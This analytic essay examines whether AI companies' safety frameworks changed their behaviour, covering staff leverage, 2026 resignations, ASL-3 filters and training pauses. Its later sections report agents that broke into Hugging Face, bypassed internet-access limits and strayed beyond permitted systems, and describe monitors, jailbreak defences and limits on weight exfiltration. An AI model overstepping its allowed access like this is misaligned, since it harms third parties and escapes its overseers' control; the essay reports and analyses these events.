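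Engineers who see a harm may not have the power to prevent it. In *It's About Power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns at work, which ranged from software bugs to whether their industry should exist. People with insecure jobs or immigration status found it hard to object, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need collective power more than they need help spotting problems.

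Some decisions aren't up to individual engineers. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that codes addressed to individual developers can't settle whether to build a product at all, because the business decides that. The most important clauses of a safety framework concern decisions of this kind. An engineer can improve Heron's biology filter on her own initiative, but she has to persuade someone else to postpone the release.

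None of these interview studies used a random sample, and people who agree to talk about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The studies also mostly describe work on fairness, privacy and similar harms, under policies less detailed than AI safety frameworks. Comparable research at frontier laboratories is hard to find, so the evidence from them consists of public remarks, accounts by former employees and second-hand reports of conversations.

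### Using the framework against managers

A written commitment gives staff and outsiders something specific to point to. Oliver Habryka, the forum operator who had objected to the term "responsible scaling", spent several years asking Anthropic employees whether the company had broken an earlier promise not to push forward the state of AI capabilities. Many disputed that it had. In 2026 he recalled that in almost every such conversation, employees said any such promise was vague, while the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to. He said they told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

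This is one critic's memory of private conversations, and he was already unhappy with the company. If he is right, many employees treated the RSP as firmer than it turned out to be, since Anthropic later dropped the pause commitment. Other critics said people had relied on the commitment when choosing where to work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of RSPs with METR and now works at Anthropic, replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

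Karnofsky's account of work at Anthropic gives a more useful example of leverage. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it published a report explaining why they met its standard. Staff later had to decide whether to exempt certain customers from the filters or change how the filters worked. Karnofsky said people often objected that the company would have to explain any such change in its next update to the report. The objection put pressure on colleagues, but they could still make a change they thought justified.

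He isn't a neutral witness, because he is an employee describing a policy he helped run and is married to Anthropic's president. But he described a particular argument that people used before decisions, which makes his account better evidence than a general statement that staff take safety seriously. He also said that most of the effect of RSPs depends on companies having some people who take them seriously. That fits the research on corporate codes, and it means the same text could be useful at one company and useless at another.

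Making a promise precise doesn't necessarily make it easier to enforce. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which was supposed to prevent AI from disempowering humanity. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, reports that the team received only about 1 to 2%. Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained publicly about a struggle for computing power when he resigned in 2024. Apparently nobody inside the company could make the executives keep the pledge, even though it gave a specific figure.

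### The resignations of 2026

Employees who can't change a decision can leave and say why. Several safety and research staff did so in 2026. They usually didn't say that the companies had broken their safety promises, although commentators often treated their departures as evidence of this.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February. In a letter to colleagues, he wrote that he had often seen how difficult it was to let "our values govern our actions", according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026). He said he saw this in himself and in the organisation, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't cite a particular incident or decision. NDTV reported that commentators took his letter to mean that compromises on AI safety may have led him to resign. His quoted remarks don't link his resignation to Anthropic's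 rewritten RSP, which was published about two weeks later.

Jacob Coxon made a much more direct accusation when he left Anthropic in September, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Yet he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners in future. His main objection was to a private company entering a race to build superintelligence at all, and Anthropic could do that while following every rule in its RSP.

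IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports Coxon's view that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. If he is right about Anthropic, employees' concern about the danger could be a reason to keep going, so a framework that reminds them of it wouldn't necessarily slow them down.

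Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with Coxon, the researcher who resigned, that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance above 10% within a decade. He also said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence but was "trying its best". He therefore endorsed Coxon's view of the danger without agreeing that Anthropic was irresponsible.

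David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He resigned in the autumn after three and a half years. In an Atlantic essay, quoted at length in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that people needed to look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about culture. As far as he knew, he had never worked with anyone at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft fly safely or preventing nuclear meltdowns.

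Robinson wrote that OpenAI was failing to take the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next". This is similar to what Ali and colleagues heard about launches at other companies. He felt he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but said the pace of work had made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026). If the person who led the writing of the framework couldn't slow the company down, junior staff would probably find it harder. However, complaining about too little care isn't the same as saying that OpenAI had broken the framework.

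OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Both accounts could be true, because a company can stop for serious problems and still rush its everyday work. thezvi went further than Robinson's essay, arguing that people determined to get around rules will always find a way if the culture is weak. But Robinson called for redundancy and careful planning, as in nuclear plants and airports, which would presumably mean more written procedures.

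Some readers doubted the motives of people who resign. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report about Robinson's departure, quotes online commenters who wanted anyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they held and had sold. Coxon is harder to dismiss over Anthropic stock, because he left after four months and staff there must stay for six before their shares vest.

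The same report covers three OpenAI safety researchers whose departure became public in early October. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information in breach of company policy. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, argued that the company hadn't said enough about the kind of information involved to justify such a serious step. OpenAI's statements don't show whether the three were trying to expose a safety problem. Still, their colleagues now know that the company will dismiss people for breaking its information rules, and this could make them more cautious about taking evidence of a broken safety commitment outside the company.

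Resignations are also a biased sample. An engineer who cites the framework in a meeting and gets another month of testing has less reason to leave, and confidentiality rules may prevent her from describing what happened. The public therefore hears more about arguments safety staff lost than those they won.

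## Have frameworks led companies to add safeguards?

The strongest case for a framework's influence is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Opus 4 was the first model released with ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, and Anthropic has since credited its Responsible Scaling Policy with pushing it to build them. OpenAI made similar decisions in July 2025 and February 2026, when it treated two products as "High" under its Preparedness Framework. Both companies added safeguards as their models approached a threshold, but it's harder to establish that the threshold was the reason.

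### What ASL-3 required

The RSP required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The requirement also applied if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold, so the company could have to add the protections even if nobody had shown that the model reached it.

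Half of ASL-3 concerned misuse, and required Anthropic to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts to extract dangerous help. Anthropic had to map the threats, build several layers of defence, have testers attack them, fix breaches quickly and monitor the results. It also had to decide which trusted customers could have exemptions, and to cover models running on its partners' servers.

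The other half concerned theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not against governments that targeted it specifically. Anthropic narrowed this half in a revision dated 14 May 2025, shortly before the release.

### What Anthropic built

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main defence against misuse, Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Staff listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

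The filters mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get around a model's safeguards. Biosecurity experts had told Anthropic that an attacker would mostly need help with long processes involving many questions. A jailbreak that works only once is of little use for that. The filters often block single facts too, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin, but Anthropic didn't design them to do that.

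Slower monitoring systems look for dangerous conversations that the filters missed, and outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks. When someone finds one, a language model generates many variations of it, and engineers use them to retrain the filters. Anthropic aimed to do this within days or weeks.

For security, the company added more than 100 controls. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy them in under three hours, but at one megabyte a second it would take more than eleven days, which gives security staff time to notice. (These figures are invented, and Anthropic called its own limits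 preliminary.)

In its policy, Anthropic anticipated that 5 to 10% of its employees would work on security. It later reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles, so it narrowly reached the expected range and had some discretion about whom to count.

Some evidence suggests that these measures were more than symbolic. Outside auditors had reviewed the first design of the security controls and suggested important improvements, although the only available account of the audits is Anthropic's own. The new data limits also made staff find out how information was leaving the company's systems. But Anthropic said it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

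Anthropic has published little about how much of a burden the safeguards were. It described the extra computing as "moderate" and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests. In February 2026, it said the overall burden on its operations had been reasonable. Without figures, we can't tell whether the safeguards were burdensome enough to count against the null hypothesis.

### Did the threshold come first?

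The timing of the misuse filters is consistent with the forcing-function theory, since work on them increased as Anthropic's models approached the threshold. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in September 2023, and its researchers published the classifier method in January 2025. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, the company decided to protect its next frontier model whether or not tests showed a need. Claude 3.7 was well below the threshold but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons.

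In July 2023, two months before it announced the RSP, Anthropic published a post that discussed requiring a second person's approval for access to the weights. The RSP therefore can't have been the source of the idea, although it may have led the company to automate the control or apply it more widely.

Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 on some tests related to CBRN weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic still hadn't determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and called its decision to apply them precautionary. But by its own summary of the rule, Anthropic had to apply the protections if it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it may have had less choice than "precautionary" suggests.

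Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time, judged it to be far below the threshold, and left it under the older protections. The same leadership treated the two models differently, in line with the rule. This supports the view that the framework led to the added safeguards, but it isn't decisive, since a company without a framework would also have good reason to put a costly filter on only its more dangerous model.

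The most direct evidence comes from Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who helped run the RSP. He believes the company wouldn't have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP. In his account, researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. The policy then helped people with different managers and priorities work towards the same goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many of their departments.

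He wrote this after the decision and isn't a neutral witness, so suppose he would be only twice as likely to give this account if the RSP mattered as if it didn't. Someone who started at even odds would then put the probability that the RSP mattered at two thirds.

Karnofsky's criticisms make the account more believable. He wasn't sure the filters deserved all the effort they received. He thought the RSP had led Anthropic to build up its security faster, but worried that the focus on weights had distracted from many small, unglamorous improvements. Staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others assumed a lower standard, which Karnofsky thought the company probably met even without the new data limits. The case for the RSP's influence is therefore stronger for the filters than for the security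 controls.

Anthropic could have removed the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It kept them, even though a long laboratory trial it supported had not settled how dangerous its models were. When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it lowered none of its existing safeguards, as Williams and Freund noted. By then the company may have kept the filters out of habit, or because removing them would have looked bad, so we can't infer much about why it built them from the fact that it kept them.

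### OpenAI's "High" designations

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other software to carry out tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI decided to treat the product as High for biological and chemical risks as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product had reached that threshold.

The test results don't explain the decision very well. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an analysis by AI Lab Watch, the agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had released o3 in April without calling it High, even though it had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the agent seemed riskier than earlier models on certain tests. These accounts could both be accurate, since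 the agent could be similar to o3 overall but riskier on some tests. The agent could also look up answers online, which made some of its scores hard to interpret.

Something else may have changed between April and July. OpenAI may have worried about a model that could act on the web, or wanted to match Anthropic's decision two months earlier. Its safeguards may also have been ready by then. If so, their readiness made the High label possible, whereas in a simple if-then commitment the label comes first and triggers the safeguards. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the published results.

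OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added a system to monitor its answers, and planned to ban offenders and fix weaknesses quickly. AI Lab Watch reports that the training prevented bad answers for 88% of inputs in one test and 97% in another, and that the monitor scored 84% on a third set. The UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI found ways around the safeguards. OpenAI fixed those, so it's unclear how hard it would be to find new ones. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* also lists biological testing by SecureBio, an outside organisation.

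It is much less clear whether OpenAI's framework led it to strengthen security. The framework requires stronger protection against theft for High models, but AI Lab Watch found only one paragraph on the subject in the system card and no explicit claim that OpenAI had met its standard. The standard is also vague enough that an outsider could hardly disprove such a claim. OpenAI's framework, like Anthropic's, seems to have affected filters more visibly than security.

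NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for using the High label before it had definitive evidence. OpenAI then described its next flagship model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in almost identical words, after its Safety Advisory Group recommended this. It then extended the safeguards to GPT-5-Codex, a version for programming. One precautionary decision had set the default for later models, so people who wanted to remove the safeguards would have to argue for it, although nobody had established that the first product was dangerous.

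The cyber designation came more gradually. OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, and expected its models to cross that threshold soon. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* described GPT-5.2-Codex as significantly stronger in cybersecurity but still below High. With GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it treated the model as High. It later placed GPT-6 Astra in the next category, Critical.

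According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help stealing credentials. Automated monitors also look for suspicious activity and send the riskiest requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable of hacking. OpenAI expected this rerouting to affect very little traffic. It says its Preparedness Framework required the extra safeguards. This is only the company's published explanation, but OpenAI had also publicly predicted that its models would cross the framework's threshold, which gave its engineers an obvious reason to prepare.

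### Opus 5.5 and the next threshold

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as past the first of two chemical and biological thresholds in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but not the second. The first covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The second covers models that can significantly help stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, whose weapons could do far more damage than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

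A model past the first level gets ASL-3 protections. Anthropic has said that if it finds a model has passed the second level, it will extend protections at least that strong to more uses, identify the most worrying ways such an attack could happen, and send policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. It placed Opus 5.5 between the two levels, so it could keep its existing type of protection and did not have to take these further steps.

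Reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "significant" help or how experienced a team has to be. By February 2026 Anthropic's models already passed most of the biological tests that staff could run quickly, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either. Longer studies might be more informative, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The Opus 5.5 decision is weaker evidence that frameworks add safeguards than the Opus 4 decision, because it continued existing protection without adding a new kind of safeguard.

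| Model | Company's finding | Main reason for doubt | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3 | Later studies didn't settle the question | Misuse filters and more than 100 security controls |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High in biology and chemistry | Test results similar to o3, which wasn't High | Refusal training, monitoring and bans; security unclear |
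| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated as High in cybersecurity | No definitive evidence that it reached High | Monitoring, with risky requests sent to a weaker model |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Past the first chemical and biological level but not the second | Quick tests couldn't show whether risk was high or low | Continued ASL-3 protection |

### Other explanations

A company without a framework might have added the same safeguards. Anthropic reports that some other companies have introduced filters for biological weapons similar to its own, but this doesn't settle the question if those companies have frameworks too. A proper comparison would need a developer with an equally capable model, a similar business and no framework.

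The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) offers indirect evidence, because it grades companies on both their frameworks and their risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the best grades for their frameworks, from B- to C, and all three got C+ for risk assessment. Meta came next on both measures, followed by xAI, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed both. Companies with better frameworks therefore seem to assess their models' risks more thoroughly.

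The pattern does not hold for current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got C- in that category, ahead of Meta and xAI, whose frameworks had better grades. This might mean that companies focus on the severe risks their frameworks name, or equally that the companies most worried about severe risks do better on both frameworks and testing. DeepSeek's lack of a framework is only one of several reasons it might not build what Anthropic built. It also publishes the weights of its models, and anyone who downloads them can run a model without DeepSeek's filter.

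Fear of legal liability is another possible explanation. If a terrorist used Claude to make a weapon, Anthropic could face lawsuits whether or not it had an RSP. But a company mainly worried about lawsuits or embarrassing headlines would probably want to block any dangerous answer, including the sarin formula. Anthropic concentrated on jailbreaks that could support a long weapons project, and that focus fits the wording of the RSP better than it fits fear of liability. The focus also fits a sincere attempt to reduce the danger, so it is evidence only against liability as the main reason.

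Customers may have had more influence on security. Anthropic's report on ASL-3 cites several security certifications, including ISO 27001, which business customers often ask for. Many of the company's controls, such as restrictions on what software employees can run, are common at other companies. Customers had much less reason to ask for limits meant to prevent the theft of model weights, and even less reason to want a biology filter, which might block their own harmless questions.

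The RSP explains the classifiers better than any of these alternatives, but it is hard to rule out that it made no difference, since the people who wrote it might have demanded a filter in 2025 anyway. Karnofsky's account suggests that without the RSP they would have got a weaker filter, because many busy departments had to cooperate. An internal record of a department first refusing and then agreeing because of ASL-3 would make his account much more convincing.

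### A test of non-binding goals

Karnofsky also thinks the old RSP was effective mostly because everyone at the company knew that leaders had publicly committed to a goal, not because of the threat of having to stop development. Staff who endangered the goal met resistance, and others could take the matter to senior management. If he's right, public goals might work nearly as well without a binding rule.

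Since February 2026, Anthropic has been trying to motivate safety work with the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Missing a goal doesn't stop a release, but the company has to update the goals publicly, and all full-time employees can read the unredacted version. Karnofsky expected leaders' annoyance, public embarrassment and performance reviews to provide enough pressure. He wanted ambitious but achievable goals because the much harder requirements for the level after ASL-3 had felt daunting and abstract, and had not created the same urgency as those for ASL-3.

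By 19 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* and the Roadmap's own log, the company had met most of the goals that had come due, though not always in their original form:

| Goal | Original target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic set no follow-up goal |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
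| First phase of a study of extremely secure working conditions | 15 May 2026 | Postponed on 5 May; finished on 30 September |
| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Finished on 30 September |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
| Measures to keep Claude in line with its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved; retired on 19 October |
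| Internal jailbreak testing better than the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

Meeting the jailbreak testing goal is the most impressive success. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could match the combined efforts of hundreds of outside researchers. It tested an automated system on eight questions against each of three generations of its biology filters, and compared the results with the best human attempts. The automated system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human attempts had taken weeks or months. Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself, but it had announced the standard in advance, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards.

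Finishing nearly three months early doesn't show that Anthropic did the work because of the deadline, though. Jailbreak testing also helps sell safe products, and better AI models may have made it easier to automate. The data report and the two security projects due in September suggest more strongly that deadlines mattered, because Anthropic finished them within three days of their deadlines. But it may have chosen dates it already expected to meet, and it had been "highly confident" about the data report.

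The postponed security study shows how much Anthropic can change its Roadmap goals. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic delayed the first phase by four and a half months so that staff could work on another Roadmap goal, a broader set of security improvements. This was a sensible reason, and the change may have reduced risk. The final prototype didn't focus on the physical security controls in the original plan, and Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of the goal. A binding rule might have required a formal amendment for such a change.

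The goal Anthropic came closest to missing concerned Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave. The company kept the document public and checked its models against it. It also tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. An additional check of the training data had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so staff stopped running it routinely. Eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal to consider which alignment goals would be more effective.

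In July, Anthropic had also changed its promise to update the public version. It originally aimed to publish within 90 days of an internal revision, but now aims to publish within 90 days of using a model trained on the revised text, which could be much later. Anthropic called this a clarification. Publishing the principles that a working model follows makes sense, but the new wording is easier to satisfy.

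The data-retention project may be better evidence of the Roadmap's influence than the completed goals are. After finishing its report, Anthropic started a major project to improve how it keeps data for certain future models. It declined to set a public deadline because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure. If that was correct, Anthropic can complete some large safety projects without a threshold or a Roadmap goal, so work that appears in the Roadmap might have happened without it.

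Anthropic has two harder goals due on 1 January 2027. The first is an AI system that can investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement. The second is a set of central records of all its critical AI development work, which AI would check for theft, sabotage and other suspicious behaviour. Like the ASL-3 filters, and more than a report or a prototype, these records will need cooperation from departments across the company, including some whose own work will be watched more closely.

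## Have frameworks slowed development?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly paused training, postponed it or kept finished models off the market. Most of these decisions followed an accident or a judgement by senior staff. The companies gave a capability threshold as the reason for only one of them, OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, and an accident a few weeks earlier had already given OpenAI another reason for caution.

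Some of these decisions slow research more than others. Postponing training delays a company's next model, whereas withholding a finished model from customers loses sales but leaves researchers a model they can still use to build the next one.

### The pauses and delays

According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for about four months. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, dates the delay from February to June and reports Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic announced the model in April but called it too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group got access to it the same day. In February, the month the delay began, Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause.

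In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused for about two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward successful attempts.) Constantin and Kahn (2026) both reported the pause, but relied on OpenAI's announcement.

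Anthropic had accidents too. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters story about the company's share prospectus, describes four models that reached real computer systems because of a mistake in setting up a test. Anthropic afterwards suspended some hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from late August, that the training pause had lasted several weeks.

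OpenAI paused again in September, without setting an end date. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the decision to an agent that bypassed limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Both accounts describe the pause as a reaction to something OpenAI's agents had done.

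Within days, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model didn't reliably keep to the tasks and systems it had permission to work on.

Anthropic announced more measures on 30 November, including a delay in training its next model. In the table, "none known" means no known public statement links the decision to a clause in the company's framework.

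| When and who | What stopped | How long | Stated trigger | Framework clause | Reported cost | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June, Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | About four months | Too dangerous for the public | None known | Much of a lead of several months | Anyone can see the release date; only insiders know when the model was ready |
| Summer, Anthropic | Some hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Models reached real systems during tests | None known | No figure | Anthropic staff |
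| From 7 August, OpenAI | Work on GPT-6 Astra without stronger controls | Unclear; release began on 3 September | Possible Critical hacking ability | Critical threshold | About 20% extra computing for monitoring | OpenAI staff |
| August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning before release; largest planned run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | Hugging Face break-in | None known | Two weeks of training | OpenAI staff |
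| September, OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No end date | Agents broke limits on what they could reach | None known | No figure | OpenAI staff |
| September, OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Missed its planned October release | Poor results in internal safety tests | None known | A lost product launch | Anyone can see it isn't on sale; only insiders know the results |
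| November to January, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Higher standard for security and alignment | None known | Six weeks of a lead of a few months | Anthropic staff; perhaps evaluators working there |
| November, Anthropic | General release of some advanced models | Until safeguards improve | Models fell short of a higher standard | None known | "Costly delays" | Anthropic staff |
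| From November, Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Concern about AI that improves itself | None known | No figure | No announced outside check |

### Astra, from suspicion to release

Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, is the best candidate for a case where a threshold changed a schedule. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in the model, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stronger controls. That day it also began requiring its new monitoring whenever Astra used software tools. According to Constantin, the monitoring samples every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

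According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company ended the hold on its largest run on 28 August, designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, and began releasing the model to selected organisations two days later.

OpenAI therefore imposed the restrictions 25 days before it made the formal designation. It had also ended the hold on its largest run by that date, so the designation can't have caused the hold. If the threshold slowed anything, it did so in early August, when OpenAI only suspected that Astra had crossed it.

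When OpenAI published its rule on Critical models in 2025, it hadn't yet specified the safeguards needed to end a halt in development. If staff still had to specify them in August, the rule could have delayed Astra because nobody had done that work in advance. But OpenAI didn't apply the rule in its strictest form, since it let some work on Astra continue under stronger controls. That is understandable, as it hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, but it makes it harder to tell whether executives were following the rule or just being careful.

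The break-in is the obvious rival explanation, since it gave executives reason to worry about a model that might be even better at hacking. We can partly separate the two causes by looking at which models the new rules covered. If the threshold was the reason, we would expect special rules for Astra, and OpenAI did impose some. But the break-in better explains why OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model that it hadn't rated Critical.

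Anthropic's treatment of Mythos also weakens the case for the threshold. The company kept the model from the public for months although no known clause required it to, so a developer can restrict a worrying model without having a "Critical" category.

We also don't know how long Astra's release was delayed. It began 27 days after OpenAI announced the restrictions, but some of that time would have gone on ordinary preparation. To work out the delay, a researcher would need the launch date OpenAI had in mind before August. The threshold probably helped OpenAI decide which model to restrict, and the break-in probably made it more willing to stop work at all.

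The effect on access is easier to see. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. As with Anthropic's biology filters, the threshold seems to have affected safeguards more than timing.

The monitoring may eventually slow OpenAI more than the August pause did. If a 20% overhead means 20% more computing for the same training, every ten-week run would take twelve weeks on the same chips. OpenAI could avoid the delay by buying more chips.

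### Anthropic's delay without a pause commitment

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the company wanted better security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) before training the next generation. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

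Anthropic says it is using the delay for safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff, including senior team leaders, to this work, on top of the dozens already moved. Most come from the teams that make models more capable. The company has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Before using a major new training method, staff assess whether it is safe and whether they could still monitor the resulting model. But smaller research projects are continuing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

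Nine months before the delay, Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause, and no other rule is known to have required the delay. This counts against the idea that developers slow down only when a rule forces them to. The old rule may still have been useful, because Anthropic might have started the delay sooner, or made it longer, if the rule had still been in place.

The framework could also have influenced the decision less directly. Amodei's condition closely resembles the commitment Anthropic dropped, because both require the next generation of training to wait until protections catch up. Staff had worked under that commitment for more than two years, so a delay of this kind may have been easy to propose.

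The Frontier Safety Roadmap offers another possible link. Anthropic finished the first phase of its study of extremely secure working conditions on 30 September, less than four weeks before it first disclosed a delay. The study may have convinced managers that the existing security wasn't good enough. Both explanations are guesses, but the company's records from October could confirm them or rule them out.

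Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, on 26 October. NDTV reports that the risk section disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model. The stated reason was to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights and other intellectual property. Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay that Amodei announced in a public essay five weeks later, which seems likely.

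The two descriptions differ slightly. Amodei gave alignment as a reason alongside security, and "more than a month" became "at least six weeks". Anthropic may have found more work to do in the meantime, or it may have chosen the reason that mattered most to each audience. NDTV's headline says that Anthropic halted training, but if pretraining was due to start in November, there was nothing to halt when the company filed the prospectus in October.

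### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. On this view, the public has only the company's word that it postponed anything.

That may be slightly too strong. METR had researchers at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff to estimate how fast the company was developing AI. They were there when Anthropic filed the prospectus, so they could have seen the training schedule, although checking it wasn't the purpose of their visit. Amodei says that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could confirm when training starts in January, and might be able to find old plans that mention November.

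A comment under StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some other models and may have planned to spend the weeks of the pause on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. An employee could expose an invented date, but would have little to expose if the dates were accurate and the delay happened to fit Anthropic's existing plans.

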